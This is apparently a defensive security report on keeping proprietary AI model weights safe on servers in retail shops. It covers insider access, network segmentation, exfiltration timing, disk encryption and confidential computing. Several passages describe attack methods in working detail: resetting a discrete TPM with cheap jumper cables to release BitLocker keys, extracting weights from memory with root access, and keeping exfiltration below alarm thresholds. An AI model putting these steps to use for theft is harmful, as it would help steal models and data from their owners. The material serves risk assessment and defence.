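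A chain that patches 99% of its 2,000 shops still leaves 20 vulnerable, and automated scans can find them. Some may have nobody maintaining their servers. Censys tracked four business products for more than two years and found that the share of hosts on the oldest versions barely changed, probably because their owners had abandoned them. A shop with a single server also has to stop the model when it restarts the machine after an update. Updating at night avoids that disruption, but a faulty update sent to every shop could stop every kitchen by morning. A chain should therefore test each update in a few shops, update the rest within days, and record the software version at every site.

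### Shared passwords and flat networks

If every shop's server has the same administrator password, whoever gets it from one shop can log in to all of them, and the logs won't show who did it. Organisations are slow to fix such weaknesses. When Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of other companies' suppliers, half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions took almost eight months to fix. The delay for shop servers may be shorter or longer.

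Patching can't make up for bad passwords. CIS's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 83% of incidents in which an intruder gained extra rights involved no software flaw. Attackers often used poor settings, excessive permissions or stolen credentials. Each server needs its own administrator password, and each technician needs a personal account.

On a flat network, every device can reach every other. If a shop puts its tills, cameras and model server on one network, an intruder can move easily from the weakest device to the rest. An attacker can also use the model server to probe the network, as happened in the LMDeploy attack. The program was meant to fetch an image from an address supplied by the user, but the attacker gave it addresses inside its own network. In eight minutes, they used it to look for cloud credentials, databases and an administration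 page that they couldn't see from outside. The same method could reach a shop's tills if they shared a network with the model server.

RAND recommends separating the systems that process model weights from other systems. A shop's switch and firewall can divide its network into segments for tills, cameras, the model server, management controllers and guest Wi-Fi. The firewall can then allow the cameras to send video to the model server and the server to send warnings to the tills, and block all other traffic between segments. But devices in the same segment can usually still reach each other.

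Zero-trust networking removes this default trust. NVIDIA contrasts it with the older "castle-and-moat" approach, in which a network is hard to enter but trusts everyone inside. Under zero trust, each person or device gets only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. In NVIDIA's supermarket example, some users can see alerts but change nothing, while others can update the AI application without managing the machine. An outside supplier may also have access to manage an application. Such limits matter to retailers, since third parties were involved in 68% of retail breaches, according to Verizon.

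A till might have to present a digital certificate before the model server answers it. An attacker who plugs a device into the switch then gets a network connection but no answers from the server. The protection is weaker if the attacker takes over a till that has a valid certificate, or puts a harmful image in front of a camera whose feed the server accepts. The chain also has to issue, renew and cancel certificates for thousands of devices, and an expired certificate could stop a checkout.

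### When the connection drops

A server's logs and alarms reach head office only while the connection works. Microsoft warns that disconnected sites can't rely on live threat detection, new security rules or the cancellation of old permissions. A technician dismissed in the morning might therefore still be able to log in to a server that has been offline since the night before. Microsoft recommends that servers enforce their rules locally and postpone risky operations that they can't verify.

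During a network outage, log entries collect on the server's own disk, where an intruder with full control can delete them. Linking each entry to the one before it with a cryptographic checksum lets head office detect changes to entries it received before the outage. An intruder can still rewrite everything recorded since, so the shop's firewall should keep a separate log.

AWS can treat a server that stops reporting as an emergency, but a retailer that did the same with its shop servers would get too many alarms. If each shop's connection works 99.9% of the time, a chain of 2,000 shops has an average of two offline at any moment, mostly because of ordinary faults. A backup mobile connection makes lost contact rarer and therefore more suspicious, and log messages need very little capacity.

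### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. Model sizes are usually given in bytes and internet speeds in bits per second, so for an internet line the size has to be multiplied by eight first. A USB drive that writes 400 MB per second can store a 5 GB (5,000 MB) model in about 13 seconds. The same model is 40,000 megabits, which takes 400 seconds, or about seven minutes, to send over a 100 Mbit/s line.

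| Size of the copy | To a USB drive at 400 MB/s | Over a 100 Mbit/s line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 GB | 13 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 250 GB | 10 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 1 TB | 42 minutes | 22 hours |

A person watching outbound traffic has a reasonable chance of stopping a 22-hour copy, but a seven-minute copy may finish before anyone reads the alert. A patient thief can also stay below the alarm's threshold. If a server normally sends 1 GB a day and the alarm sounds at 3 GB, the thief can take almost 2 GB a day without setting it off. At that rate, copying a 5 GB model would take about two and a half days, and 1 TB about 500 days.

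An alarm on outbound traffic is much less effective if the server normally sends a lot of data. One camera streaming to head office at 4 Mbit/s produces about 43 GB a day, so the transfer of a 5 GB model could easily be mistaken for a normal rise in traffic.

A thief can also shrink a large model before sending it. Storing weights at 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts their size to about a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. That reduces 1 TB to 250 GB, and the transfer time from 22 hours to 5.6. The smaller versions are still useful, since SentinelLABS found that 72% of the models on exposed Ollama servers were in 4-bit formats.

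For small models, limiting where the server can send data works better than watching how much it sends. Sysdig recommends letting inference servers connect only to the storage that holds their models and to the logging system. The shop's firewall should enforce this, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a rule set on the server itself. An attacker could still send data to their own account with the same cloud storage provider if the firewall allows the whole service.

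The limits also have to apply inside the building, because a thief could copy data to another machine in the room and carry that machine out. The Gemini server's 100-gigabit link could in theory send 1 TB in 80 seconds, although the disks may be slower.

Outbound monitoring does not protect against someone removing the disk, because the weights never cross the network. Pulling out a drive takes seconds whether it holds 5 GB or 1 TB.

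## Checking the people who can touch the server or log in to it

People with a reason to be in the room are best placed to pull out a drive unnoticed. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that reducing this risk deserves serious effort. RAND attributes a large part of the risk to mistakes, such as an employee plugging in a stray USB stick to find out whose it is.

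### How cloud operators vet and limit their staff

Microsoft screens everyone, including interns, before they start work. According to Microsoft's *Personnel management overview*, the checks generally cover identity, education, past jobs, criminal records, sex-offender registers and sanctions lists, as far as the law allows. Employees who maintain its online services in the United States must also pass a separate background check at least every two years. If it lapses, they lose access until they pass again. Suppliers must screen every worker who needs to enter Microsoft's buildings or use its network, and Microsoft tracks the results.

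RAND's benchmark for SL3 is stricter, with background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. Frequent checks may catch a new conviction sooner, but they can't reliably detect someone who hides their intentions. Ana Montes, one of RAND's examples, spied for Cuba from inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade.

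Operators therefore also limit what a vetted person can do. AWS issues only temporary permissions, and an approved employee has to apply on behalf of outside workers. When someone leaves the company, their entry in Amazon's personnel system closes and their access ends automatically. At Microsoft, access also ends automatically when someone moves to another job. Microsoft's escorts have to review what their visitors do, while a supervisor in the control room watches by camera.

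Few of the people who write or run a cloud company's software ever go near the machines. According to the title of Wong's post, one percent of Google employees get to visit a data centre. The machines are locked down against the staff who do work on the floor, and AWS's administrators can't log in to the servers that run customers' virtual machines. A technician can replace a disk but can't simply read the weights from the running server, while an engineer who administers the server remotely can't take the disk. To steal a model, one of them would have to recruit the other or defeat the protections on the other's side. The companies' documents describe how this separation is designed to work, but they don't give figures for how often staff need exceptions.

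Two-person rules apply the same idea to single actions. At SL3, at least two people have to approve each change to sensitive code, and RAND warns against any feature that lets one person force a change through. Several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each time anyone copies the full weights. At SL4, even two people can't reach the machines without further approval, which guards against two people colluding to steal.

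### Who can reach a server in a shop

More people have access to a shop's server than most managers would guess. NVIDIA mentions the outside vendors who manage applications, and RAND cleaners and maintenance workers. The other entries in the table are inferences from how shops usually work.

| Who | Why they have access | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Shop staff | The server shares a room with stock, coats or the kettle | Unplug it, plug something in, let a stranger in |
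| Managers | They hold the keys and the alarm code | Open the cabinet alone after closing |
| Cleaners | They often work when the shop is empty | Leave a device behind unseen |
| Landlord and building contractors | They may have keys and need to reach wiring or pipes | Enter without the retailer knowing |
| Field technicians | They repair the server, tills or network | Open the case with a good excuse, and perhaps log in |
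| Application vendors | They manage software from outside | Change the software or copy data in many shops at once |

People whose jobs have nothing to do with computers can still have the access needed to tamper with them. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and installed keyloggers (devices or programs that record what people type) in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. A server kept in a shop's cleaning closet gives the same opportunity to a real cleaner or someone posing as one.

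Honest workers can also help an attacker without knowing it. RAND points out that a recruiter can hide their identity and aims, and tailor their story to the person they approach. They might say they are paying people to try a new product. In a shop, a caller could claim to be from head office and ask an assistant to plug in a "diagnostic" stick. In *The Impact of Retail Theft & Violence Report* (2025), a survey of 70 retail companies by the National Retail Federation, the American trade body, 62% said phone scams had become more frequent, the highest share for any kind of fraud.

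### How often shop staff change

Official figures for staff turnover are good but need careful reading. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average total separations rates by industry and region* gives monthly departures as a share of jobs in the United States, including resignations, dismissals and all other departures.

| Industry, 2025 | Average departures per month | Over 12 months |
|---|---|---|
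| Hotels and restaurants | 5.5% | 66% |
| Retail | 3.8% | 46% |
| All jobs | 3.3% | 40% |
| Information, which includes many technology companies | 2.8% | 34% |

The right-hand column multiplies the monthly rate by 12. It doesn't mean 46% of a shop's workers leave each year, because three people who leave the same Saturday job in turn count as three departures. The retail rate has fallen from 5.4% a month in 2021.

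At the 2025 rate, a shop with 20 workers has about nine departures a year, or 45 over a plausible five-year server life. A chain of 2,000 such shops has about 18,000 a year. If one in a hundred departing workers kept a key or a working door code, about 180 people a year would leave with access to a shop. One in a hundred is only illustrative, but a retailer can replace it with its own figure by counting the keys it failed to get back last year.

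Retail and the information industry differ less than the reputation of shop work suggests. The bigger difference is in how a worker's access ends on their last day. AWS's systems cancel the worker's badge automatically, whereas a shop manager has to ask for a metal key back and can't tell whether the worker copied it.

Staff turnover makes it easier for an attacker to place someone inside a shop, though it isn't evidence of dishonesty and most people who leave do no harm. RAND treats placing an insider as requiring a lot of effort, because the spy has to be a strong candidate for a sensitive job. Getting into a shop that hires nine people a year requires less effort, but the job may not give access to the server closet.

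### What employee-theft figures do and don't show

In the National Retail Federation's 2023 survey, as Security Management (2023) reported it, American retailers attributed an average of 29% of their losses to theft by employees and 36% to theft by outsiders. These losses, which retailers call shrink, came to 1.6% of sales in 2022, or $112.1 billion.

Stores in another survey, by the consultancy Jack L. Hayes, caught 44,834 employees stealing in 2022, up 18% from the year before, according to Security Management's *How to Steal Like a Retail Insider*. In an older edition of the survey, companies caught one in every 35 employees in 2017, Security Magazine reported. At that rate, a chain with 40,000 workers would catch about 1,140 a year.

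These numbers deserve some caution because they depend on how hard a company looks for thieves and leave out anyone who wasn't caught. The National Retail Federation also campaigns for tougher laws on retail crime, and in 2023 it withdrew an estimate of what organised crime costs shops. Fortune (2023) reported that an analyst had wrongly linked the federation's survey to another group's $45 billion figure, and that the federation couldn't confirm where that figure came from. The correction didn't concern the share of theft by employees.

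A larger problem for an assessor is that the surveys are about goods and money. The four most common methods were stealing merchandise, refund fraud, stealing cash and passing goods to friends or family. A worker can sell stolen trainers the same evening, but to sell a model's weights they need some idea of what the file is and a buyer who wants it. The surveys therefore support guarding against staff stealing the server to resell it. They give no rate for attacks on models, so one in 35 is not an estimate of a shop's yearly chance of a breach.

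The missing buyer may be an outside attacker. RAND notes that capable attackers can hire local criminals anonymously, at almost no risk to themselves, and that a criminal might offer someone $1,000 for a small favour. The attacker can then threaten to expose that person unless they do more. A low-paid worker with a key to the closet may find the first offer tempting and think it harmless.

### How a contractor's login exposed Target

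The best-known retail breach through a supplier happened in 2013, but attackers could still use the same method. Criminals broke into Target, a large American chain, with a login they had stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor, which had remote access to Target's network for routine business such as billing. In 2014 the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee found that the contractor's weak security had given the attackers their way in.

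The contractor's login had nothing to do with payments, but Target hadn't isolated its most sensitive systems well enough to stop the attackers from reaching the tills. There they installed software that copied card details as customers paid. Target's security tools raised alarms when the attackers installed the software and again when they prepared to send the data out, but the company didn't act in time. The attackers took about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

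RAND lists the case among supply-chain attacks and gives the total as 110 million customers. The attackers got in with the contractor's password, but RAND's one-line account says they used the heating and cooling system, which is easy to misread as meaning they hacked the equipment.

A vendor who manages a model in a shop is in a similar position to that contractor, but often has more control over the machine. Verizon's figures on third parties in retail breaches show that the problem persists. Target could have stopped the attack by requiring a second proof of identity from the contractor, separating its networks or responding to the alarms. An assessor can ask to see all three protections for each vendor with a login, and should ask who at the vendor shares that login.

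### One corrupt insider in the cloud

One corrupt engineer with the right permissions at a large cloud provider can harm far more customers than a corrupt shop assistant can, so the cloud's better vetting doesn't necessarily make it more secure. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that handles logins for other businesses, as an example of how far such access can spread. The criminal group Lapsus$ got in through one of Okta's suppliers and gained access to 366 companies.

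Running models in shops doesn't remove this kind of insider, though. A chain's central administrators can usually log in to every server it owns, and so can the vendor that manages the application. Like cloud engineers, they have access to many servers, but probably fewer people check their work. The chain also has to guard against local keyholders, who can physically reach the servers.

For secret weights, the number of people with access matters more than how many shops each person can reach, since a thief needs only one copy. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out. It would let at most 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. If five people at each of 2,000 shops have a key to the server room, 10,000 people can reach a machine that holds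 a complete copy.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is capped at a few dozen people, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argues that tighter software interfaces make the number less important, because people who can use a model but can't read its weights are less of a danger. Confidential computing applies the same idea to the people who run the machine.

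SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights. A customer's IT department is a third party to the model owner, so the rule, read strictly, forbids giving that department an ordinary administrator account on a server that holds the owner's secret model, however well the customer has vetted its staff.

### What a site operator can do cheaply

Shops will not screen their cleaners every six months, but they can cut the number of people who could harm their servers and make it easier to find out who caused any harm.

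The site operator should first list by name the people who may open the cabinet, ideally no more than four or five at each shop. A lock with a separate code for each person is better than a shared key, because the manager can delete one code on a worker's last day without changing anyone else's. The payroll system can remind the manager to do this. Staff should be able to report a lost key without fear of punishment, as RAND recommends for lost devices, because a worker who expects to be blamed may not report it for weeks.

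Numbered seals over the case screws and drive bays show whether someone has opened the machine. They cost little, but they only work if someone checks the numbers against a list. At ten minutes per shop per month, these checks would take a chain with 2,000 shops about 330 hours a month. A skilled intruder may be able to replace a seal, so spare seals should be kept at head office, not in the shop.

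Microsoft tracks requests for entry to its data centres in a ticketing system, and a chain can do the same with the work orders it already issues for repairs. A technician without a work order number doesn't get in. The manager should confirm the work order by calling head office on a phone number already on file, not one the visitor supplies. Someone stays with the technician, writes down the times of arrival and departure, and photographs the seals before and after the work. Once a month, head office can compare these records with the server's log of restarts and case openings, and it should investigate any case opening on a day with no work order.

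Nobody at the shop needs administrator rights on the server. A manager may need to see alerts and restart the machine, but a technician who replaces a fan needs no login. If a repair requires one, head office can issue a password that works only on that server and expires the same day. Application vendors need access only to their own software. This also gives a small site some of the separation between physical access and administrator access found in data centres, because the person with the cabinet key doesn't have the administrator password, which is held in another city.

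Colleagues often notice trouble before it shows up in any log. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of stealing data, which found that in almost 40% of cases people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. A phone number for reporting concerns costs almost nothing, but it only helps if someone at head office follows up the calls.

Even without administrator rights, someone alone with the server can try to start it from their own USB stick or move its disk to another computer, which may bypass the passwords set by head office.

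## Protecting a server that may be stolen: encryption, verified start-up and tamper detection

A server in a shop usually has to restart without help. If the power fails at night, nobody is there to type a password, so the server must unlock its disk and load the model by itself before opening time. A thief could steal the server and rely on it to unlock itself elsewhere. The standard protections try to let the server unlock itself only while it is running the right software.

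### Encrypted disks and their keys

Programs such as Microsoft's BitLocker and LUKS, which is common on Linux, encrypt a whole disk with one key. As Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) explain in *faulTPM*, these programs store several locked copies of that key next to the data, one for each approved way of opening the disk, such as a passphrase or a recovery code. The disk is therefore only as secure as the easiest of these to break. A retailer that lists the recovery codes for all its shops' servers in one spreadsheet has to guard that spreadsheet as carefully as the servers.

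Disk encryption protects the data on a drive if an intruder removes it from the server or the operator sends it away because it is faulty. Once the server has started, encryption doesn't protect the data from programs with permission to read the disk, because the system has already unlocked it.

To restart without help, the server usually relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and records what software the computer started with. Some TPMs are separate chips on the main board, and others run as firmware inside the processor. The encryption program seals the disk key, encrypting it so that only this TPM can decrypt it, and only under set conditions. The drive then stays locked in any other computer. But a thief who takes the whole server also has the TPM, and the protection then depends on those conditions.

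### Checking the software at start-up

With secure boot, the server's firmware blocks start-up software that lacks a signature from an approved party. This stops an intruder from starting the machine with a system they have altered. However, the list of approved parties is often broad. Many computers accept versions of Linux that carry a Microsoft signature, so an intruder may be able to start such a machine from an ordinary Linux USB stick.

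Measured boot doesn't block anything itself. Before each piece of start-up software runs, the one before it calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and sends this measurement to the TPM. Software can't overwrite the TPM's registers with a value of its choice. It can only add to them:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Suppose a register starts at zero and the server loads firmware f and then a start-up program b. The register ends at H(H(0 ‖ f) ‖ b), where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. If an intruder has replaced b, the register ends at a different value, and there is no practical way to find a further measurement that would bring it back to the right one, so the TPM keeps the disk key sealed.

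Genuine updates can also change the start-up measurements. If these no longer match the ones the disk key is sealed to, BitLocker requires the recovery key, which shop staff may not have. A retail chain therefore needs to reseal the disk key as part of any update that affects start-up.

Both kinds of check end once the system is running, so neither detects an attacker who later breaks in through a flaw in the inference software.

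### Limiting the damage afterwards

A read-only system partition limits what such an attacker can leave behind. NVIDIA recommends dividing the drive so that the part the server starts from is hard to rewrite. Changes to the running system then disappear at the next restart. The model, its settings and the logs usually have to stay on a writable part of the disk, where an attacker can still replace the model file. The server should therefore check the model's signature each time it loads it.

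Remote attestation lets head office check a server from a distance. The TPM signs the server's start-up record, and head office compares it with the expected record before trusting the server with data or passwords. This can expose a server that someone restarted with altered software. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) points out that attestation shows which software is installed but doesn't guarantee what the device then computes.

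A case sensor helps against attacks on the main board, but it may not protect drives that slide out of the front. If the sensor shuts the server down as well as sending an alert, it still has some effect when an intruder has unplugged the network.

Remote revocation, the last step, cancels a missing server's certificates and passwords to keep the thief out of the chain's other systems. It can't remove data already on the disk, and a command to erase the disk never reaches a machine that stays offline. Credentials that expire after a day or so are safer because they stop working even if nobody notices the theft, but a long network failure will also lock out shops whose servers haven't been stolen.

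### Getting the key out of a TPM

A separate TPM sends the disk key to the processor over wires on the main board. In 2011 *Security Through Amnesia* warned that an attacker who tapped this connection could obtain disk keys. In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) put the cost of the equipment at about $10 for a small microcontroller and $1,499 for a professional analyser. TPMs can encrypt this traffic, which stops an eavesdropper from reading the key.

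Encryption doesn't stop another attack that Werling and colleagues tried on a laptop and a workstation running Windows 11 with BitLocker's default settings. They started each machine from a Linux USB stick and copied its log of start-up measurements. Then they reset the TPM without restarting the computer, which set its registers back to zero. They did this by briefly grounding a pin in the laptop and by disconnecting the TPM's power in the workstation.

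They could now feed the TPM the measurements that a normal Windows start would have produced. One entry in the Linux log was wrong because a different Microsoft certificate approves Linux, so they calculated the right one from a certificate that Microsoft publishes. The TPM released the key, and they could read and change everything on the disk. Each attack took less than ten minutes of physical access and needed only jumper cables costing at most $5.

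The tests covered two machines with the same model of TPM, and neither was a server. Some main boards may tie the TPM's reset to the whole computer's, which would block the attack. But the weakness comes from how measured boot works, not from a fault in one product, and Werling and colleagues report that the attack also works against LUKS. A BIOS password, which a user must enter before the machine starts, adds little protection because on many machines an intruder can clear it by moving a jumper on the main board.

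Because this attack reproduces the expected record, it can also undermine remote attestation. It may still leave an unexplained restart and an open case, and head office should investigate either one.

Werling and colleagues recommend TPMs inside the processor, where there are no exposed wires to tap or reset. These can also be broken, though with more effort. Jacob and colleagues disturbed the voltage of AMD's built-in security processor and extracted a secret unique to that chip, which let them decrypt everything the firmware TPM stored, whatever conditions protected it. The attack takes two to three hours of physical access, which is hard to get in a shop but easy once the server has been stolen.

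Adding a PIN stops the reset attack, because the TPM then requires the PIN before it releases the key. The TPM also limits guessing. Windows allows one attempt every ten minutes after 32 failures, so trying all million six-digit PINs would take about 19 years. An attacker who has broken into the TPM itself can guess without that limit, and BitLocker's protection then depends entirely on how hard the PIN is to guess. A computer can try a million PINs quickly, but a long passphrase still protects the disk. In the 2023 study, disks set up with the Linux tool systemd-cryptenroll had no protection left once the TPM was broken, even with a PIN.

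If a shop's server needs a PIN to start, someone has to type it, and staff may write it on the server. A chain can instead keep part of the disk key at head office and send it to the server at each start. A stolen server then can't decrypt its disk once head office has cancelled its access. However, if an intruder forges the start-up record while the server is still on the shop's network, head office may send its part of the key. The shop also can't restart its server while its connection to head office is down.

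Chains with many sites need this extra factor most. The 2,000-shop example allowed protection to fail in one intrusion in 200, but a separate TPM with no PIN would probably fail far more often than that against people who know the reset attack.

### Reading the model from memory

On ordinary hardware, a running server must keep its model weights unencrypted in memory to calculate with them, and the disk encryption key is usually there too. Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power, and for longer if chilled, but after an hour without power there is nothing left in memory to read. In a cold-boot attack, the intruder either chills the chips and quickly reads them in another machine, or restarts the server into a small program that copies the memory.

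*Security Through Amnesia* proposed keeping the disk's master key in a processor register instead of in memory. That protects the key but not the weights, which are far too big for a register. Features such as AMD's Secure Memory Encryption and Intel's Total Memory Encryption encrypt all of memory with a temporary key, so an attacker who reads chilled memory chips gets only encrypted data. However, the processor decrypts that data for the software running on it, so an attacker who controls the operating system can still read the weights.

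In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) extracted the weights of three small models, two for images and one for language, from the memory of an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and other edge devices. A Jetson's main processor and AI accelerator share the same memory chips. Naskar used a standard NVIDIA driver interface to find where the weights sat in memory, then read them through a Linux file that gives direct access to memory. The extracted weights matched the originals byte for byte.

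The attack exploited no software flaw, but it needed root access, the highest level of permission on Linux. The site operator's IT staff would normally have that, and so might a vendor that administers the machine or an intruder who had already taken it over. A burglar with no login would not, but on a server with a separate TPM the reset attack could give them root access, since someone who can write to the disk may be able to add an administrator account.

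Root access usually also lets someone copy the model file from the unlocked disk, so Naskar's result matters most to a model owner who encrypts the file separately and lets the software decrypt it only in memory. On such a machine, encrypting the file doesn't keep the weights secret from the site operator.

### Decrypting only inside the accelerator

Naskar's remedy, Tessera, is a design for a small decryption circuit between the accelerator and shared memory, which would hold the weights only in encrypted form. The circuit would decrypt them 64 bytes at a time as the accelerator fetched them and put the result in the accelerator's on-chip memory, which the main processor can't read. A protected part of the chip would check the application's signature before giving the circuit its key. Hardware would wipe the decrypted weights before the accelerator switched to another job.

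The circuit combines the model's key with the memory address of each 64-byte block to make a keystream, a sequence of random-looking bits. It then obtains the weights M from the encrypted data C and the keystream K by

M = C ⊕ K

where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Every block needs its own keystream. If two blocks shared one, an attacker could combine their encrypted forms and K would cancel out, leaving M₁ ⊕ M₂. Many models contain long runs of zeros, and if M₂ is all zeros, the result is M₁ itself.

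The keystream depends on the address, not the data, so the circuit can prepare it while the data is still on its way. On the Xavier, Naskar measured 16.8 nanoseconds to generate a keystream in software and 43.2 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory. From these figures, Naskar estimates that Tessera would keep about 98.5% of normal memory speed, compared with 72% if decryption began only when the data arrived.

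Nobody has built the circuit in silicon, and Naskar describes the projected speeds as idealised upper limits. The design hides the weights but doesn't detect changes to them. If someone flips a bit of C in memory, the same bit of M flips too, and a few such changes could make a model misread what its camera sees. Naskar calls fixing this the highest priority before production. The design also doesn't address power and emission leaks or attacks that disturb the chip's voltage. An owner can't buy this protection for a Jetson today, but confidential computing on some server processors and GPUs tackles the same problem with hardware already on sale.

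### Power use and radio emissions

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. An attacker who knows a model's inputs can try possible values for one weight, predict how power use would vary from run to run for each value, and compare the predictions with thousands of recordings. The value whose prediction matches best is probably correct.

Researchers have gone from identifying models to reading some of their weights. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues used a Jetson Nano's emissions to easily distinguish 15 well-known image networks. *BarraCUDA* (2023) describes recovering weights from the Jetson Nano and the newer Orin Nano. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer network on an Orin Nano, typically using 100,000 to 300,000 recordings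 per weight. They placed a probe right next to the exposed chip and chose the network's inputs.

The Kraken team also picked up signs of individual weights from a metre away, through a sheet of glass, on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They assumed they already knew seven weights and used two million recordings to look for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. They say this isn't yet a practical attack, and that metal shielding would stop the leak at a distance. Shielding would do less against someone who can open the machine.

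*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with *Kraken*, makes a strong case that stealing a whole model this way is very hard. In its simulations, an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements needed 5,000 recordings to extract an 8-layer image network and 20,000 for an 11-layer one. The same attacker needs fewer than ten to find a standard AES encryption key. For ResNet-18, a common network with 21 layers to extract, 200,000 recordings weren't enough, and the analysis alone cost more than $5,000.

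Real measurements are noisier. When the noise was set to match the BarraCUDA experiments, the simulated attack exactly recovered only 34% of a trained network's first-layer weights and under 2% of its second-layer weights, even with more than 12 million recordings. The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with depth, so this method looks infeasible against large language models with around a hundred layers.

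Some smaller targets are less secure. Qaiss and colleagues found that an attacker who recovers the first few layers needs less data to train a good imitation of the rest. They studied weights stored as 16-bit fractions and left open whether whole-number weights, such as those in the Kraken network, are easier to read. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of extra weights, and a thief then needs only those. Some of this work is still small in scale. *Guess My Weight* (2026) describes recovering a single weight from power measurements.

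For a server in a shop closet, leaks of this kind are a minor risk compared with an unlocked disk, because someone who can spend days beside the running server with a probe usually has easier ways to copy the model.

### How well researchers have tested defences for small devices

Many cameras, terminals and phones use Arm processors with TrustZone, which divides the chip into a normal world for everyday software and a secure world for secrets. Researchers have proposed many ways of hiding models in the secure world. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 44 papers, published from 2019 to 2025, on defences for models running on small devices. Only three were about physical attacks, while 27 aimed to protect the model owner's intellectual property. All 44 include some kind of experiment, but very few of those experiments would help an assessor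 determine what happens when an attacker has the device on a workbench.

Fifteen of the papers divide the model, typically running the sensitive layers in the secure world and the rest outside, partly because secure memory is limited. According to Kiri and colleagues, the smallest TrustZone chips have only tens of kilobytes of it. Their system, VECODI, leaves the model in normal memory and uses a small amount of code in the secure world to control access to it. It also lets the model owner limit how many requests the device will answer, because an attacker can imitate a model by collecting enough of its answers. On the single development board they tested, VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, to the running time. The study did not cover side channels or hardware tampering.

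TrustZone alone doesn't encrypt memory, so an attacker who reads the memory chips can also read secrets from the secure world. GuardiaNN, one of the designs in the review, keeps data encrypted in main memory and decrypts it only in memory on the processor chip, an approach similar to Tessera's.

In one study covered by the review, researchers examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. Advanced methods that read memory or measured side channels worked on test devices but often failed on real apps, while copying the model out of the app's installation package succeeded for nearly half of the models. Another team built a tool that could reuse the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps. These results come from phone apps rather than shop servers, but they suggest that an assessor should first check whether anyone can simply copy the model file.

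### Attackers and measures compared

The table assumes the server has all the baseline measures. An "extra factor" is a passphrase or part of the disk key that head office supplies at each start.

| Attacker | Disk key held by the TPM alone | TPM plus an extra factor | Verified start-up and unchangeable partition | Attestation and revocation | Case sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls out a drive | Stops the attack | Stops the attack | No effect | No effect | Alerts only if it covers the drive bays |
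| Starts the server from a USB stick with the case closed | Keeps the disk locked | Keeps the disk locked | Blocks unsigned software | Can reveal the changed start-up | No effect |
| Opens the case and resets a separate TPM | Fails within minutes | Passphrase holds; head office may still send its part if the server is on the shop's network | Fails, because the intruder forges the record | Attestation can fail; revocation works once someone notices | Alerts if connected |
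| Steals the server and breaks into AMD's firmware TPM | Fails within hours | Long passphrase holds with BitLocker; head office's part holds if the thief can't obtain it | Fails | Revocation protects other systems | Little effect after the theft |
| Chills the memory of a running server | Fails | Fails | No effect | Too late for the weights | May alert; memory encryption is the better defence |
| Has root access to the running server | Fails | Fails | Removes some planted changes at the next restart | Revocation can end the access | No effect |
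| Records power use or emissions | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Alerts if the attacker opens the case |

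## Running the model under confidential computing

None of the measures so far protects the weights from someone with root access to the running server, such as the site operator's IT staff. Confidential computing is meant to provide that protection. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The model owner releases the key to the weights only after checking what is running there. NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, a design that customers and suppliers can copy, for running proprietary models this way on a company's own servers. NVIDIA last updated it in June 2026.

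### How the processor and GPU keep the operator out

Many servers run a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones and can normally read everything inside them. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, features of recent server processors, can create a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the main operating system ever holds. An administrator who copies that memory gets only encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, add that the hardware detects attempts to corrupt the memory or put back old contents. The operator's software still starts the virtual machine and can switch it off.

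A large model runs mostly on a GPU, a separate chip with its own memory. In confidential mode, the GPU reserves a region of that memory that the rest of the server can't read, and it disables the tools programmers normally use to inspect a running job. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on keys and encrypt all the data they exchange. The encrypted data passes through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the operator can see. On a server with several NVIDIA Blackwell B200 GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs.

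Confidential computing is newer on GPUs than on CPUs, and harder for outsiders to check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, found that it encrypts the contents of commands sent to the GPU but leaves some information about the command queue readable. The study concluded that the mode secures bulk data but not always the context around it, and that NVIDIA's proprietary components make a full analysis difficult.

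### From an encrypted file to an answer

Suppose a shop's staff use an assistant to answer questions about returns. The assistant runs a proprietary model with 70 billion parameters stored at 4 bits each, so the file is about 35 GB. The model owner encrypts the file before sending it out. The shop's server can then download it over an ordinary connection and keep it on an ordinary disk, because the file is useless without the key.

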